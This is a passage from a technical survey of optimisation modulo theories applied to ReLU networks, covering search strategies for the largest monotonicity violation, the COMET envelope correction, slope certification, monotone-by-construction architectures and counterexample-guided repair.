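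For a ReLU network on a bounded domain that includes its boundary, these unreached values occur only at intermediate steps of the search. In other problems, the final result can be an unreached value. *A Proposal for an OMT Extension to SMT-LIB*, by Tsiskaridze, Reynolds and colleagues, reserves the answer `limit-optimal` for this case. Its example is minimising 1/x over positive x, where 1/x approaches 0 but has no smallest value.

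An objective can also be unbounded. The linear program in line 4 detects this for the current assignment, and the loop stops with the answer ∞. Bjørner and Phan's solver can test for it beforehand with a single call. It adds a constant ∞, larger than every ordinary number, to the arithmetic and checks whether v ≥ ∞ is satisfiable. For a network whose inputs all have limits, the answer should never be ∞, so that answer points to a mistake in the query, such as a missing limit.

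If a timeout interrupts the loop, the stored pair is still available, and u is a lower bound on the maximum. In the example, a run that stopped during the third call would already have the maximum, but no proof that it is the maximum. The proposed standard response to a timeout is `non-optimal`, or `unknown` if the solver has found no satisfying values.

### Searching by halving the range

Line 6 accepts any improvement, however small, whereas binary search requires a larger one. It starts with an upper limit on v, chooses a pivot between u and this limit, and temporarily adds v > pivot to the formula. If the SMT solver finds an assignment, the linear program maximises v over it, often going beyond the pivot, so the range can shrink by more than half. If the solver finds none, the pivot becomes the new upper limit.

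Pure binary search may never finish. For the example network, interval arithmetic put the output between −18 and 20, so v is at most 38. Suppose the solver has already found the pair with v = 2. The first pivot is 20, and no pair has a violation above it. The next pivots are 11, 6.5 and 4.25, and the upper limit keeps moving closer to 2 without reaching it. Sebastiani and Tomasi call this a "Zeno" loop, after Zeno's paradox of Achilles and the tortoise.

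Many solvers can report which constraints they used in a proof of unsatisfiability. If v > pivot is not among them, then v > u was already impossible and the search can stop. However, a proof may use v > pivot even when another proof would not need it, so this test does not guarantee that the search ends. Sebastiani and Tomasi therefore follow every failed binary step with one linear step. In the example, after v > 20 fails, the solver tries v > 2, which also fails, so the search ends.

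Binary search usually needs fewer calls than linear search, but more of them are unsatisfiable. Unsatisfiable calls tend to take longer because they have to cover the whole space of phases, while a satisfiable call can stop at the first suitable assignment. A high pivot, however, makes it easier to reject large parts of that space early. An adaptive version of Sebastiani and Tomasi's solver measures the progress per conflict of the latest binary step and the latest linear step, then continues with whichever kind of step made more.

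Bjørner and Phan's experimental bisection method used the proof from each failed call to calculate an upper limit lower than the pivot. It still performed worse than the simple loop on the problems they tried, because Z3 spent a lot of time refuting values that were too high.

The difference between strategies can also be small. In *Pushing the Envelope of Optimization Modulo Theories with Linear-Arithmetic Cost Functions*, Sebastiani and Trentin (2015) timed three strategies on 544 whole-number problems from hardware and software verification. In one of their two configurations, the adaptive strategy took about 88,700 seconds in total, linear search 91,700 and binary search 99,600. The other configuration gave nearly the same times, and every run solved all the problems. None of the problems involved a neural network. A pair query on a network can start from very loose upper limits, so the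 strategies could compare differently there.

### Moving the loop inside the search

The offline procedure restarts the SMT solver with a stricter constraint after each improvement. In Sebastiani and Tomasi's inline procedure, the SMT solver runs only once, and the loop takes place inside its SAT search. When the arithmetic solver accepts an assignment, it also maximises v for that assignment. If the maximum is u, the SAT solver learns the single-literal clause v > u, jumps back to the point before its first guess, and continues the search with this clause.

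In both versions, every assignment includes the constraint v > u from the start, so the solver can abandon a partial assignment as soon as the arithmetic shows that it cannot lead to a larger violation. This is a form of branch and bound, the standard method of mixed-integer programming.

Both versions also reuse learned clauses. The clause that links neurons 4 and 5 in the example is a fact about arithmetic, so it stays valid in every later call. A clause that depends on v > 1 also stays valid, because v > 2 implies v > 1. So three calls take much less computation than three separate searches, if the SMT solver keeps its clauses between calls.

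After an interruption, the offline solver has to repeat some guesses and checks to get back to where it was, and its linear program starts from scratch. The inline solver avoids much of this repetition, and its linear program continues from the point the arithmetic solver has just found. It also does not need to extract the set of constraints behind each failure.

During binary search, the solver may fail to use learned clauses whose conditions already hold. Suppose the pivot is 10 and the linear program finds a violation of 12. Clauses learned under this pivot have the form "if v > 10, then ...". The search now considers only violations above 12, so the condition always holds, but the arithmetic solver may fail to derive v > 10 from v > 12. The inline procedure therefore adds v > 10 as a separate clause, which is logically redundant but activates all the clauses that depend on it.

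Sebastiani and Tomasi also describe an improvement they call tightening. In their example, the solver minimises a cost that is at least a + 15, where a is at least 0, and the cost is known to be between 0 and 16. With a first pivot of 8, the solver finds that no cost below 8 is possible. Ordinary binary search then raises the lower limit to 8, 12, 14 and 15, with a separate conflict each time. With tightening, the arithmetic solver calculates the highest lower limit that the first contradiction proves, and the limit rises to 15 in one step.

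The inline procedure's drawback is that it requires changing the SMT solver's code, while the offline procedure works with any solver that accepts additional constraints between calls.

Sebastiani and Trentin extended the inline procedure to handle whole-number inputs, such as an applicant's number of children. A linear program might put the worst case at 2.5 children, so the solver splits the problem into "at most 2" and "at least 3" and maximises over each part. They noticed that one round of this usually finds the best value for the current assignment, and that a further round only proves it is the best. A truncated version therefore skips the proof and returns the first value to the SAT search, which may have to visit the same assignment again.

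The other extension allows a series of related queries. After each query, the solver discards the constraints on v, which would be wrong for the next one, and keeps the clauses that follow from the unchanged parts of the formula. A lender who wants the worst violation for each of a thousand applicants could then reuse many of the clauses derived from the network.

### Several objectives

A user may want to optimise more than one quantity. Suppose a network outputs both a loan and a credit limit, with violations v1 and v2. If the objectives are separate, the solver looks for the worst pair for each output. Sebastiani and Trentin's solver does this in a single search. It maximises both violations over every assignment it finds, then requires v1 > u1 or v2 > u2, where u1 and u2 are the largest violations found so far. In lexicographic mode, the solver optimises the objectives in order. It could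 first maximise v1 and then, among the pairs that attain this maximum, find the one whose inputs are closest together. Z3 uses this mode by default, according to *νZ* (Bjørner, Phan and Fleckenstein, 2015). Pareto mode lists the solutions that can't be improved on one objective without getting worse on another. If x and y are non-negative whole numbers that add up to 10, and both should be as large as possible, Z3 returns all 11 combinations. With real numbers, the list can be infinite. For the example network, if the violation should be large and the distance between the inputs small, every distance d from 0 to 1 gives a Pareto solution with violation 2d, so a solver that returns them one at a time never finishes.

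### The solvers and how they differ

OptiMathSAT, the solver that Sivaraman and colleagues used on monotonic networks, implements both the offline and the inline procedure on top of the SMT solver MathSAT5. Z3's optimiser, νZ, follows the loop of Bjørner and Phan. It adds the maximising phase of simplex to an arithmetic solver that previously only looked for feasible points. Both solvers calculate with exact fractions and accept the file for the example network.

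SYMBA, a third solver from 2014, uses no linear program. As Sebastiani and Trentin describe it, SYMBA repeatedly calls Z3 as a black box to find points that improve an objective. To avoid an endless series of small improvements, it jumps to the limits set by the formula's inequalities or proves that the objective is unbounded. It was designed to handle many objectives at once for program analysis.

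νZ was the fastest tool on Sebastiani and Trentin's 544 problems, taking about 36,100 seconds in total, compared with 88,700 for the best configuration of OptiMathSAT. The OMT tool BCLT ran out of time on 44 of the problems. The comparison used early versions of the tools on whole-number problems, so it gives little guidance on which tool would be faster for a ReLU network today.

The generalised OMT calculus of Tsiskaridze and colleagues is a theoretical framework that covers these methods. It keeps track of the best satisfying values found so far, a formula for the region where better ones could lie, and a list of branches that divide up this region. Its three rules let the solver split a branch into smaller ones, replace the best values with better ones found in a branch, or delete a branch that contains no solution. When no rule applies, the stored values are optimal.

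Linear search never splits the region, while binary search splits it at a pivot. With either strategy, the calculus always finishes if no infinite sequence of improvements exists and the solver splits only finitely often. Whole numbers with an upper limit meet the first condition, but real numbers generally do not. Tsiskaridze and colleagues prove that a hybrid strategy also finishes if an optimum exists and no branch is unbounded. This strategy looks for better values with an optimisation procedure such as simplex instead of a plain satisfiability call. Sebastiani and Tomasi's loop is an example of it. The 2024 paper presents the calculus without an implementation.

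OMT also had no official standard input language in August 2025, when Tsiskaridze and colleagues presented their proposed extension of SMT-LIB at a workshop. The lack of a standard makes it hard to share test problems and compare results.

*Continuous Optimization for Satisfiability Modulo Theories on Linear Real Arithmetic* (Cen, Ebler and Fong, 2026) takes a different approach to finding satisfying values. It turns the formula into a smooth function whose lowest points correspond to those values. The paper's solver, FourierSMT, lets true-or-false variables take intermediate values and uses random noise to blur the boundary of each inequality. It then follows the gradient downhill, starting with strong noise to help it avoid poor local minima and gradually reducing the noise to bring back the original constraints. Finally, it rounds the result and checks it against the formula.

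This method runs well on graphics processors, whereas conflict-driven search is hard to divide among many processors. FourierSMT solved each of 100 random problems within 1,000 seconds, while seven established SMT solvers together solved 50. Adding it to those seven made the group about eight times faster on scheduling problems and five times faster on placing components on a chip. It was slower than competing solvers on small problems.

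FourierSMT can only return "satisfiable" or "unknown", and it is not an OMT solver. Cen and colleagues did not test it on neural networks. In the offline procedure, a solver of this kind could supply the satisfying values in line 2, and the linear program would then maximise v as before. For the example network, it could handle the first two calls but not the third, which has to prove that no violation exceeds 2.

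## The largest monotonicity violation and the monotone envelope

The pair query shows that the example network's output can fall by 2, but it doesn't prevent the fall. Sivaraman and colleagues use OMT to correct the outputs. For each prediction, their tool COMET (Counterexample-Guided Monotonicity Enforced Training) searches for the worst violation that involves the given input, then adjusts the output to remove it, leaving the network's weights unchanged. COMET can also retrain the network on the counterexamples it finds, but the guarantee of monotonicity comes from the correction at prediction time.

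### The upper and lower envelopes

An input x′ lies below x if none of its monotonic features is greater than in x and all its other features are the same. An upper envelope counterexample for x is an input below x with the highest possible output, provided that output exceeds f(x). COMET returns that output in place of f(x), or f(x) itself if there is no counterexample. The resulting function is the upper envelope.

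The lower envelope works in the opposite direction. It replaces f(x) with the lowest output at any input above x, if that is lower than f(x). For the example network, the three functions have these values:

| Input | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Upper envelope | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Lower envelope | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The definition of the upper envelope has two cases, but a single formula covers both:

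upper(x) = the largest f(x′) over all x′ below x

If the largest output is higher than f(x), the input that produces it is the upper envelope counterexample. Otherwise the largest output equals f(x), because the search includes x.

The formula makes it easy to prove that the upper envelope is monotonic. Suppose x lies below y. Every input below x also lies below y, so the search for y covers all the inputs in the search for x. Adding inputs cannot lower a maximum, so upper(x) ≤ upper(y). This proof assumes nothing about f except that the maximum exists. Sivaraman and colleagues prove the same theorem by considering separately the cases in which x and y do or do not have a counterexample.

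The upper envelope also raises outputs no more than necessary. If a monotonic function g is nowhere lower than f, then g(x) ≥ g(x′) ≥ f(x′) for every x′ below x, so g(x) is at least upper(x).

The largest correction the upper envelope makes equals the answer to the pair query, which is the maximum over all pairs. In the example, this correction is 2, because the envelope raises the output at input 4 from 1 to 3. A lender who knows this maximum therefore knows in advance the most the envelope could raise any applicant's loan.

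### Why the counterexample has to be the worst one

An SMT solver that looks for any input below 4 with an output above 1 could return 3.9, where the output is 1.2. Raising the output at 4 to 1.2 would not be enough, because the output at input 3 is 3 and stays unchanged, since no smaller input has a higher output. An OMT solver returns input 3 and its output of 3. Raising the output at 4 to 3 is the smallest increase that removes the fall.

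With x given, the violation f(x′) − f(x) is largest where f(x′) is largest. The fixed-input query is then:

```
the network computes f(x′) from x′
x′[i] ≤ x[i]  for every monotonic feature i
x′[k] = x[k]  for every other feature k
maximise f(x′)
```

For input 4 of the example network, x′ lies between 0 and 4, so neuron 1 is always active and neuron 5 is always inactive. Three neurons are undetermined, which gives 8 phase patterns, compared with 256 combinations in the pair query.

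### Several features at once

A verifier can check monotonicity one feature at a time, but Sivaraman and colleagues show that we cannot build the envelope that way, by finding the worst counterexample in each feature and taking the higher of their outputs. They demonstrate this with the points (3, 5) and (7, 5) of a function that should rise in both features.

Suppose f(3, 3) = 8, f(1, 5) = 6 and f(7, 2) = 5. These numbers are illustrative, and only their order matters to the argument. For the point (3, 5), the worst counterexample is (1, 5) when only the first feature is lowered and (3, 3) when only the second is lowered. The corrected output is the higher of their two outputs, 8. For (7, 5), the corresponding counterexamples are (1, 5) and (7, 2), so the corrected output is 6. Raising the first feature from 3 to 7 therefore lowers the corrected output from 8 to 6.

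The separate searches from (7, 5) miss the point (3, 3), because reaching it requires lowering both features. A joint search includes it, so the corrected output at (7, 5) is at least 8.

Separate searches are still enough to check whether a violation exists anywhere. Going from (3, 3) to (7, 5) through (7, 3) changes one feature at a time, and if the output is lower at the end, it must have fallen during at least one step. Here it falls in the first step, to at most 5 at (7, 3). A check of the first feature over the whole domain would find the pair (3, 3) and (7, 3), but a search that starts from (7, 5) and changes one feature cannot, because the pair does not include (7, 5).

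This also happens in trained networks. In *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2020) trained a network on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal records used to predict reoffending. Four of its 13 features should only raise the risk score. For one person in the data, the score rose with each of these four features when the others stayed fixed, but lowering several of them together also produced a higher score. Plotting the output against one feature at a time, a common sanity check, would have missed this violation.

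### A few seconds or 48 minutes

Sivaraman and colleagues timed both queries on Auto MPG, a dataset for predicting a car's fuel economy, using a network with three layers of 12 neurons. Finding the envelope value for one car added a few seconds to the prediction, while the pair query for a single monotonic feature took 48.29 minutes.

The difference comes partly from the second copy of the network and partly from the number of input variables to search. With one monotonic feature, a fixed-input query varies a single number, while the pair query varies every feature and needs two values for the monotonic one.

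However, the lender runs the pair query once and the fixed-input query for every applicant. At three seconds each, about a thousand fixed-input queries take as long as the pair query did. Unless the pair query returns 0, the lender still needs a fixed-input query to correct each prediction.

### What the correction does to accuracy

Sivaraman and colleagues tested the envelope on four datasets. In Auto MPG, fuel economy should fall as a car's weight, displacement (engine size) and horsepower increase. In Boston Housing, prices should rise with the number of rooms and fall as the crime rate increases. The risk of heart disease should rise with resting blood pressure and cholesterol. In Adult, a census dataset, the chance of a high income should rise with capital gains and weekly working hours. For a feature that should lower the output, the inequality in the query changes direction.

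They chose the best of five ordinary ReLU networks for each dataset and used OptiMathSAT to find the counterexamples. The results are averages over three random 80/20 train-test splits, except for Adult, which has only one split. The last two columns give the mean squared error for the first two datasets, where lower is better, and the accuracy for the others.

| Dataset and monotonic features | Test inputs with a counterexample | Network | Envelope |
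|---|---|---|---|
| Auto MPG: weight | 6.4% | 9.33 | 9.19 |
| Auto MPG: displacement | 53.0% | 9.33 | 9.63 |
| Auto MPG: weight, displacement | 54.7% | 9.33 | 9.63 |
| Auto MPG: all three | 54.7% | 9.33 | 9.63 |
| Boston Housing: rooms | 7.9% | 14.37 | 14.19 |
| Boston Housing: crime rate | 16.5% | 14.37 | 14.02 |
| Heart Disease: blood pressure | 74.9% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Heart Disease: cholesterol | 88.0% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
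| Heart Disease: both | 98.9% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Adult: either feature alone | 1.4% and 19.6% | 0.84 | 0.84 |

The second column counts test inputs that have an upper or lower envelope counterexample. These counts show that ordinary training often produces networks that are far from monotonic, even where the true relationship is probably monotonic.

The envelope changed the error by at most 0.35, while the error of the uncorrected networks varied by 2.4 to 3.2 between splits, so the small improvements could be due to chance. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that a correction might improve predictions because the network may have fitted noise in the training data and missed a simpler monotonic function.

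In the heart disease results, nearly every patient has a counterexample, yet the accuracy stays at 0.85 because it depends only on which side of a threshold each score lies. For example, a correction that raises a patient's score from 0.70 to 0.75 leaves the diagnosis unchanged.

### Choosing an envelope

COMET has to use the same envelope for every input. If it used the upper envelope at input 3 of the example network and the lower one at input 4, it would return 3 and then 1, which is the original violation. Sivaraman and colleagues choose whichever envelope performs better on the training data.

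The choice between the upper and lower envelopes can matter a great deal to the people affected. In lending, the upper envelope never reduces anyone's loan, and the lower envelope never increases one. Average error on past data does not measure who loses from a correction.

Another option is to average the two envelopes, since the average of two monotonic functions is monotonic. In the example, this gives an output of 2 at both input 3 and input 4. If the pair maximum is M, the average never changes an output by more than M/2, whereas each envelope on its own changes some output by M. No monotonic function can have a smaller maximum change, because the two outputs at the worst pair are M apart in the wrong order, so at least one of them must change by M/2 or more. Averaging requires two queries for each prediction instead of one.

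### Objections to a solver at prediction time

All four NeurIPS reviewers of the paper by Sivaraman and colleagues recommended acceptance, but three worried about the computation. One pointed out that the solver is not guaranteed to finish in a reasonable time, which weakens the guarantee of monotonicity. This objection is serious because if the search times out, the best output found so far may be lower than the envelope, and returning it could violate monotonicity. A system that must stay monotonic then has to withhold the prediction. Another reviewer thought the method was mainly useful for offline work.

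The networks were also tiny. The largest in the scaling tests had three layers of 128 neurons, and the deepest had six layers of 16. Prediction time grew with the size of the network and, much more slowly, with the number of monotonic features. Nolte, Kitouni and Williams (2023), in *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks*, read the same charts less favourably and write that the time "scales harshly" with both. They also state that COMET needs queries for each monotonic feature, but the joint search handles all the features in one query.

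Sivaraman and colleagues reply that heavy computation is justified where a violation would cause safety, ethical or legal problems. In such cases, they argue, the real question is whether machine learning is safe to use at all. That is a good reason to accept heavy computation in exchange for monotonicity, but it does not show that a solver is the best way to get it. The meta-review of their paper asked for a fuller discussion of what the amount of computation would mean for real systems.

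A different objection is that an outlier could distort the envelope. If the network gives one applicant with no income a high credit rating, the upper envelope gives at least that rating to everyone who differs from this applicant only in having a higher income. Sivaraman and colleagues answer that COMET builds the envelope from the learned function rather than directly from the data, so a single unusual data point should have little effect. They tested this by adding copies of 1% of the data, altered to contradict monotonicity. COMET did at least as well as the ordinary network on all four datasets. On Auto MPG, with weight as the monotonic feature, COMET's error was 10.50, compared with 13.54 for the ordinary network.

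The reviewer accepted this reply, but the test used COMET with retraining, so it does not show the effect of the envelope alone. It also cannot rule out that a network learns a spike anyway. In the example network, the peak of 3 at input 3 raises every output from there to the end of the domain. The lower envelope would instead cut the peak to 1, but it would spread an isolated dip to all the inputs below it.

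One reviewer suggested replacing OMT with MaxSMT, which might be faster, and Sivaraman and colleagues list this as future work. MaxSMT counts satisfied constraints, so using it would probably require dividing the output range into steps, and the result would be exact only to the width of a step.

### Steepness as another measure of severity

Liu and colleagues measure how badly a network breaks monotonicity by its most negative slope. They compute it with mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), which is linear programming in which some variables must be whole numbers. For a network with one hidden layer, each neuron j gets a variable z[j] that is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is inactive. The slope is then a linear function of these variables. For the example network it is

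slope = z1 − 2·z2 + 4·z3 − 5·z4 + 3·z5

If the solver could choose the variables freely, it would activate only neurons 2 and 4 and get −7. Further constraints therefore tie each variable z to its neuron's total y. If y lies between l and u, the constraints are y ≤ u·z and y ≥ l·(1 − z), so a positive total forces z to be 1 and a negative total forces it to be 0. With these constraints, the minimum is −2, the slope between inputs 3 and 4.

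A network is monotonic exactly when its lowest slope is at least zero, so either slope or violation size can be used to check whether the rule holds, but the two can rank violations differently. Suppose one lending model's loan falls by 1,000 dollars as salary rises from 50,000 to 50,100 dollars, and another's falls by 20,000 dollars as salary rises from 50,000 to 90,000 dollars. The slopes are −10 and −0.5, so the first model looks twenty times worse by slope, even though its violation is one-twentieth the size.

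The steepest slope limits the size of the violation, because a fall cannot exceed that slope multiplied by the distance. But the limit can be loose. For the example network, it is 2 × 5 = 10, while the true maximum is 2.

Steepness matters if the concern is that applicants might gain from a small change to their data. Computing it also requires only one copy of the network. However, it does not provide the output that should replace a faulty prediction. To find that output, Liu and colleagues formulate COMET's fixed-input query as a mixed-integer program.

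They mainly use the slope to certify a network before deployment. They train the network with a penalty on negative slopes at 1,024 random inputs, redrawn at every step. Then they compute the minimum slope over the whole domain. If it is below zero, they multiply the penalty by ten and train again. The solver often does not need to find the exact minimum, because a lower bound of zero or more already proves that the network is monotone. Once the network passes, it can make predictions without the solver.

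Deep networks are harder because the slope contains products of variables from successive layers, one product for every path through the network. Turning these products into linear constraints requires a new variable per path, so three hidden layers of 20 neurons would need 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 new variables. Liu and colleagues found that solvers could not handle even a network of this size in a limited time, such as an hour.

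They therefore split a deep network into blocks of two layers and train every block to be monotonic. If all the blocks are monotonic, so is the whole network. A monotonic network can also contain blocks that are not monotonic, so this check can reject it. However, the solver verified a block with 100 neurons in less than four seconds on a computer with 48 processor cores.

Neither the largest violation nor the steepest slope shows all the places where a network breaks the rule. In *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks*, Xu, Vaughan and colleagues (2021) visit every linear piece in a chosen region and check the sign of its slope. They start from one piece and use linear programs to find its neighbours, then the neighbours of those, until none remain. One of their small networks has 20 neurons and therefore about a million possible phase patterns, but only 91 occur in its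 domain. In one region of that domain, the search visited five pieces and found one that broke the rule. The number of pieces can still grow exponentially with the number of neurons, so the approach works best on small regions.

### Networks that are monotonic by construction

A designer can also avoid the solver and the envelope by choosing a network that can represent only monotonic functions. In 2020 this often reduced accuracy. Sivaraman and colleagues compared two such designs on Boston Housing, with the number of rooms as the monotonic feature. Min-max networks, which combine increasing linear functions by taking maxima and then a minimum, had an error of 30.88. Deep lattice networks, which interpolate between values on a grid, had an error of 15.93. The unrestricted network had an error of 14.37, and its envelope 14.19. On the Adult dataset, however, deep lattice networks matched the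 unrestricted network.

According to *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025), the oldest and simplest construction of a monotone network dates from 1993 and allows only non-negative weights. Each neuron's output then rises or stays level when its inputs rise, and so does the network's. With ReLU, such a network can represent only convex functions, whose slope never decreases, so it cannot represent a loan amount that rises with salary and then levels off at a maximum.

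Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025), in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, remove this restriction by alternating ReLU with its mirror image, min(0, z). ReLU is flat on the left and its mirror image on the right, so combining them produces a step. For example, ReLU(min(0, a·x − 0.5) + 1) rises from 0 to 1 over a distance of 1/a, which makes it almost vertical when a is large. Sartor and colleagues prove that three hidden layers of this kind, with non-negative weights, can match any monotonic function at any finite number of points. Ordinary ReLU also works with weights that are all zero or negative, if the network has at least four layers.

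Nolte and colleagues instead limit the slope of an ordinary network g to between −λ and λ in every feature, then add λ times each monotonic feature to its output. The sum has a slope between 0 and 2λ in each monotonic feature, so it cannot fall as that feature increases. Adding 2x to the example network changes its outputs from 0, 1, 0, 3, 1, 2 to 0, 3, 4, 9, 9, 12. Doing this to a finished network would ruin its predictions, so they include the extra term from the start and let training adapt g to it. They limit the slope by scaling the weights, and replace ReLU with a function that sorts small groups of values, because a ReLU network would lose too much flexibility under this limit. The designer has to choose λ large enough for the steepest rise the network should be able to learn.

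On the available benchmarks, this construction no longer seems less accurate than solver-based methods. Nolte and colleagues report an error of 7.58 on Auto MPG, against 8.81 for COMET with retraining, and an accuracy of 89.6% on Heart Disease, against 86%. They took COMET's figures from the 2020 paper, and the ranges overlap, so the advantage is uncertain. On COMPAS, their network reached 69.3% accuracy with 37 parameters, compared with 68.8% for a certified network with 23,112. These comparisons don't include unrestricted networks trained on the same data, so they don't measure how much monotonicity itself reduces accuracy.

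In one application, requiring monotonicity does reduce performance. The LHCb experiment at CERN's Large Hadron Collider uses the network of Nolte and colleagues to decide which particle collisions to keep. Collisions occur 40 million times a second, too often to call a solver for each one. In simulations, an unrestricted network rejected particles that had travelled unusually far, although physicists particularly want to keep such outliers. The monotonic network kept them, but it detected a few per cent fewer of the relevant particles overall. Nolte and colleagues consider this trade-off desirable.

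*Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) introduces Max-Monotone Networks, which have several parallel branches. Each branch takes the maximum of several sums with non-negative weights and passes it through a small monotonic network. The output is the minimum over all branches. The paper proves that these networks are monotonic and can approximate any monotonic function, using the same combination of minimum and maximum as the older min-max networks.

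Checking a finished network is co-NP-complete, and Wurm regards both construction and counterexample-guided repair as reasonable responses to that difficulty. With construction, anyone can confirm monotonicity by inspecting the network's design and weights, but the designer has to decide which features are monotonic before training. A lender who cannot or does not want to retrain an existing ReLU network can still apply the envelope, which changes only predictions that have a counterexample.

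## Training and repairing networks with worst-case counterexamples

The envelope leaves the network's weights unchanged, so every new applicant requires another solver call. Retraining changes the weights to try to remove the violations. It trains the network, uses a solver to find inputs that break the rule, adds these to the data or to the loss (the error that training minimises), and trains again. It repeats these steps until the solver finds no more counterexamples or time runs out.

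### COMET's training loop

Sivaraman and colleagues start from the best ordinary network they found and retrain it for 40 epochs. In each epoch, COMET does the following:

1. It runs two fixed-input queries for every training point, one for its upper envelope counterexample and one for its lower envelope counterexample.
2. It chooses a label for each counterexample, because the data contain no correct output for these inputs.
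3. It adds the labelled counterexamples to the training data and trains the network again.

For regression, COMET labels the training point and its counterexamples with the average of the network's outputs at those points. Suppose the example network has a training point at input 3.5, where its output is 2. The upper counterexample is input 3, with an output of 3, and the lower counterexample is input 4, with an output of 1. The average is 2, so COMET trains the network towards an output of 2 at all three inputs, which would flatten the fall in output between inputs 3 and 4.

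For classification, COMET gives each counterexample the label of its training point. Suppose the network gives a patient with heart disease a lower risk score than an otherwise identical input with lower blood pressure. COMET labels both as diseased, and training pushes both scores towards 1, which narrows the gap.

Both labelling rules are heuristics. The regression rule replaces a measured value with an average of predictions from a network that is known to be wrong nearby. Sivaraman and colleagues expected averaging to give a smoother loss, and they justify the rules by the results.

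One of their two reasons for not using the pair query here was computation time. A pair query on Auto MPG took 48 minutes, so running one in each of 40 epochs would take 32 hours and produce 40 pairs. The dataset has about 314 training cars, so COMET needs roughly 25,000 fixed-input queries. At three seconds each, these take 21 hours, and each can produce a counterexample.

The other reason is that the worst pair in the whole domain may look nothing like the data. It could be a very light car with an enormous engine, and training on it would use up the network's capacity on cars that users won't ask about. A fixed-input counterexample has the same value as a real car for every non-monotonic feature. Its monotonic features can still take any value in their range, so it is not always realistic either, but this allows COMET to find falls in the output between distant inputs that a search close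 to the training point would miss.

### Fewer violations, but rarely none

The table shows the number of test inputs with a counterexample, and the test error, before and after retraining. The last column gives mean squared error for Auto MPG and Boston Housing, and accuracy for the other datasets.

| Dataset and monotonic features | Test inputs with a counterexample | Error or accuracy |
|---|---|---|
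| Auto MPG: weight | 5 → 2 | 9.33 → 9.04 |
| Auto MPG: displacement | 37 → 10.3 | 9.33 → 9.08 |
| Auto MPG: weight, displacement | 42.7 → 22.7 | 9.33 → 8.86 |
| Auto MPG: all three | 39.3 → 15 | 9.33 → 8.63 |
| Boston Housing: rooms | 8 → 6.3 | 14.37 → 12.24 |
| Boston Housing: crime rate | 19 → 8 | 14.37 → 11.66 |
| Heart Disease: blood pressure | 49 → 7 | 0.85 → 0.86 |
| Heart Disease: cholesterol | 53 → 10.7 | 0.85 → 0.85 |
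| Heart Disease: both | 60.3 → 40.3 | 0.85 → 0.86 |
| Adult: either feature alone | 1,903 → 700 and 84 → 0 | 0.84 → 0.84 |

The number of counterexamples fell by 62% on average, but it reached zero in only one case. COMET therefore still applies the envelope after retraining. For Boston Housing with the crime rate, the envelope's error was 11.07 with the retrained network, compared with 14.02 with the original.

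The error fell in all six regression rows, which suggests that monotonicity makes the network less sensitive to noise. But the evidence is limited, because even the largest improvement, 2.71, is about the size of the variation between the three train-test splits, and the six rows come from only two datasets.

Retraining produces a series of networks, and the results above are for the one with the lowest training error. When Sivaraman and colleagues instead chose the one with the fewest counterexamples, its envelope had a higher error on Auto MPG and Boston Housing than the original network's envelope. A network with a constant output has no counterexamples, so choosing by their number alone can favour a network whose output no longer depends on the feature.

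### Repair as a min-max problem

COMET stops after a fixed number of epochs. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, ask whether a loop that runs until no counterexample remains will ever finish. They define repair as an optimisation problem over θ, the network's weights and biases:

```
minimise J(θ)
subject to  violation(θ, x) ≤ 0  for every input x in the domain
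```

J measures how badly the repaired network does its original task, for example by its training loss. The problem has infinitely many constraints, one for each input x, but they are equivalent to the single constraint that the largest violation over all x is at most 0. Repair therefore minimises J over the weights, subject to a constraint on a maximum over the inputs, which an OMT solver can be used to find. Problems whose constraints must hold for every case in an infinite set belong to the field of robust optimisation.

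The repair loop keeps a finite list of inputs. In each round, it finds weights that minimise J while satisfying the rule at every input on the list. It then finds the input where the new network has its largest violation and adds it to the list. It stops when that violation is zero or less. COMET, by contrast, adds counterexamples as training data without requiring the network to fit them.

If the loop stops, the repair is optimal. Any weights that satisfy the full rule also satisfy the finite list, so the best weights for the list score at least as well on J as the best weights for the full rule. If the best weights for the list also satisfy the full rule, no better repair exists.

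Whether the loop has to stop depends on the model, the domain and the counterexamples:

| Model and domain | Counterexamples | Does the loop always stop? |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model, bounded domain with flat sides | worst | yes |
| Single ReLU or sigmoid neuron, a range for each input | worst | yes |
| Neural network, bounded domain | worst | unknown |
| Neural network, unbounded domain | worst | no |
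| Any of these models | any | no |

For a linear model and a linear rule, the largest violation is always at one of the domain's finitely many corners. Once a corner is on the list of counterexamples, every later repair satisfies the rule there. So if the solver returns the same corner again, the largest violation is at most 0 and the loop stops. This argument doesn't apply to a ReLU network, because its worst counterexample can lie anywhere in the domain and can move whenever the weights change.

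On an unbounded domain, the repair loop can run forever, with new counterexamples appearing farther and farther out. In one of the paper's examples, the repair has to make ReLU(w·x + b) at least 1 for every real x, and w happens to be −1. Raising b fixes any finite list of inputs, but larger inputs still give an output of 0. Setting w = 0 and b = 1 would solve the problem, but the loop is not guaranteed to find that solution. A bounded domain rules out this particular failure.

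The last row matters most for OMT because it shows what can go wrong without the worst counterexample. Boetius and colleagues use the model θ − x, with the single parameter θ, whose output must not be negative for any x between 0 and 1. J is the absolute value of θ, so the best repair is θ = 1. If θ starts at 0, the worst counterexample is x = 1, and a single repair sets θ to 1. A verifier that may return any counterexample could return 1/6, then 1/4, 3/10, 1/3 and so on. Each repair raises θ just enough to fix the latest input, so θ approaches 1/2 and never reaches 1.

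The analysis of linear models also led to a better way to repair them. If the worst counterexample can only be at a few known corners, the constraints for all those corners can go into one optimisation problem, so the repair needs no loop. Boetius and colleagues tried this on small linear models that predict where a key is stored in a database. Under the stricter of two error limits, 72% of the models met their specification after this repair, compared with 58% and 30% for two loop-based methods that were allowed only a few rounds.

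### Worst or merely quick

Boetius and colleagues tested whether finding the worst counterexample is worth the extra computation by running one verifier in two modes. The optimal mode searched until it found the largest violation, while the early-exit mode stopped at the first counterexample. They repaired 34 aircraft collision-avoidance networks, a handwritten-digit classifier under 50 robustness specifications, and two sets of smaller networks.

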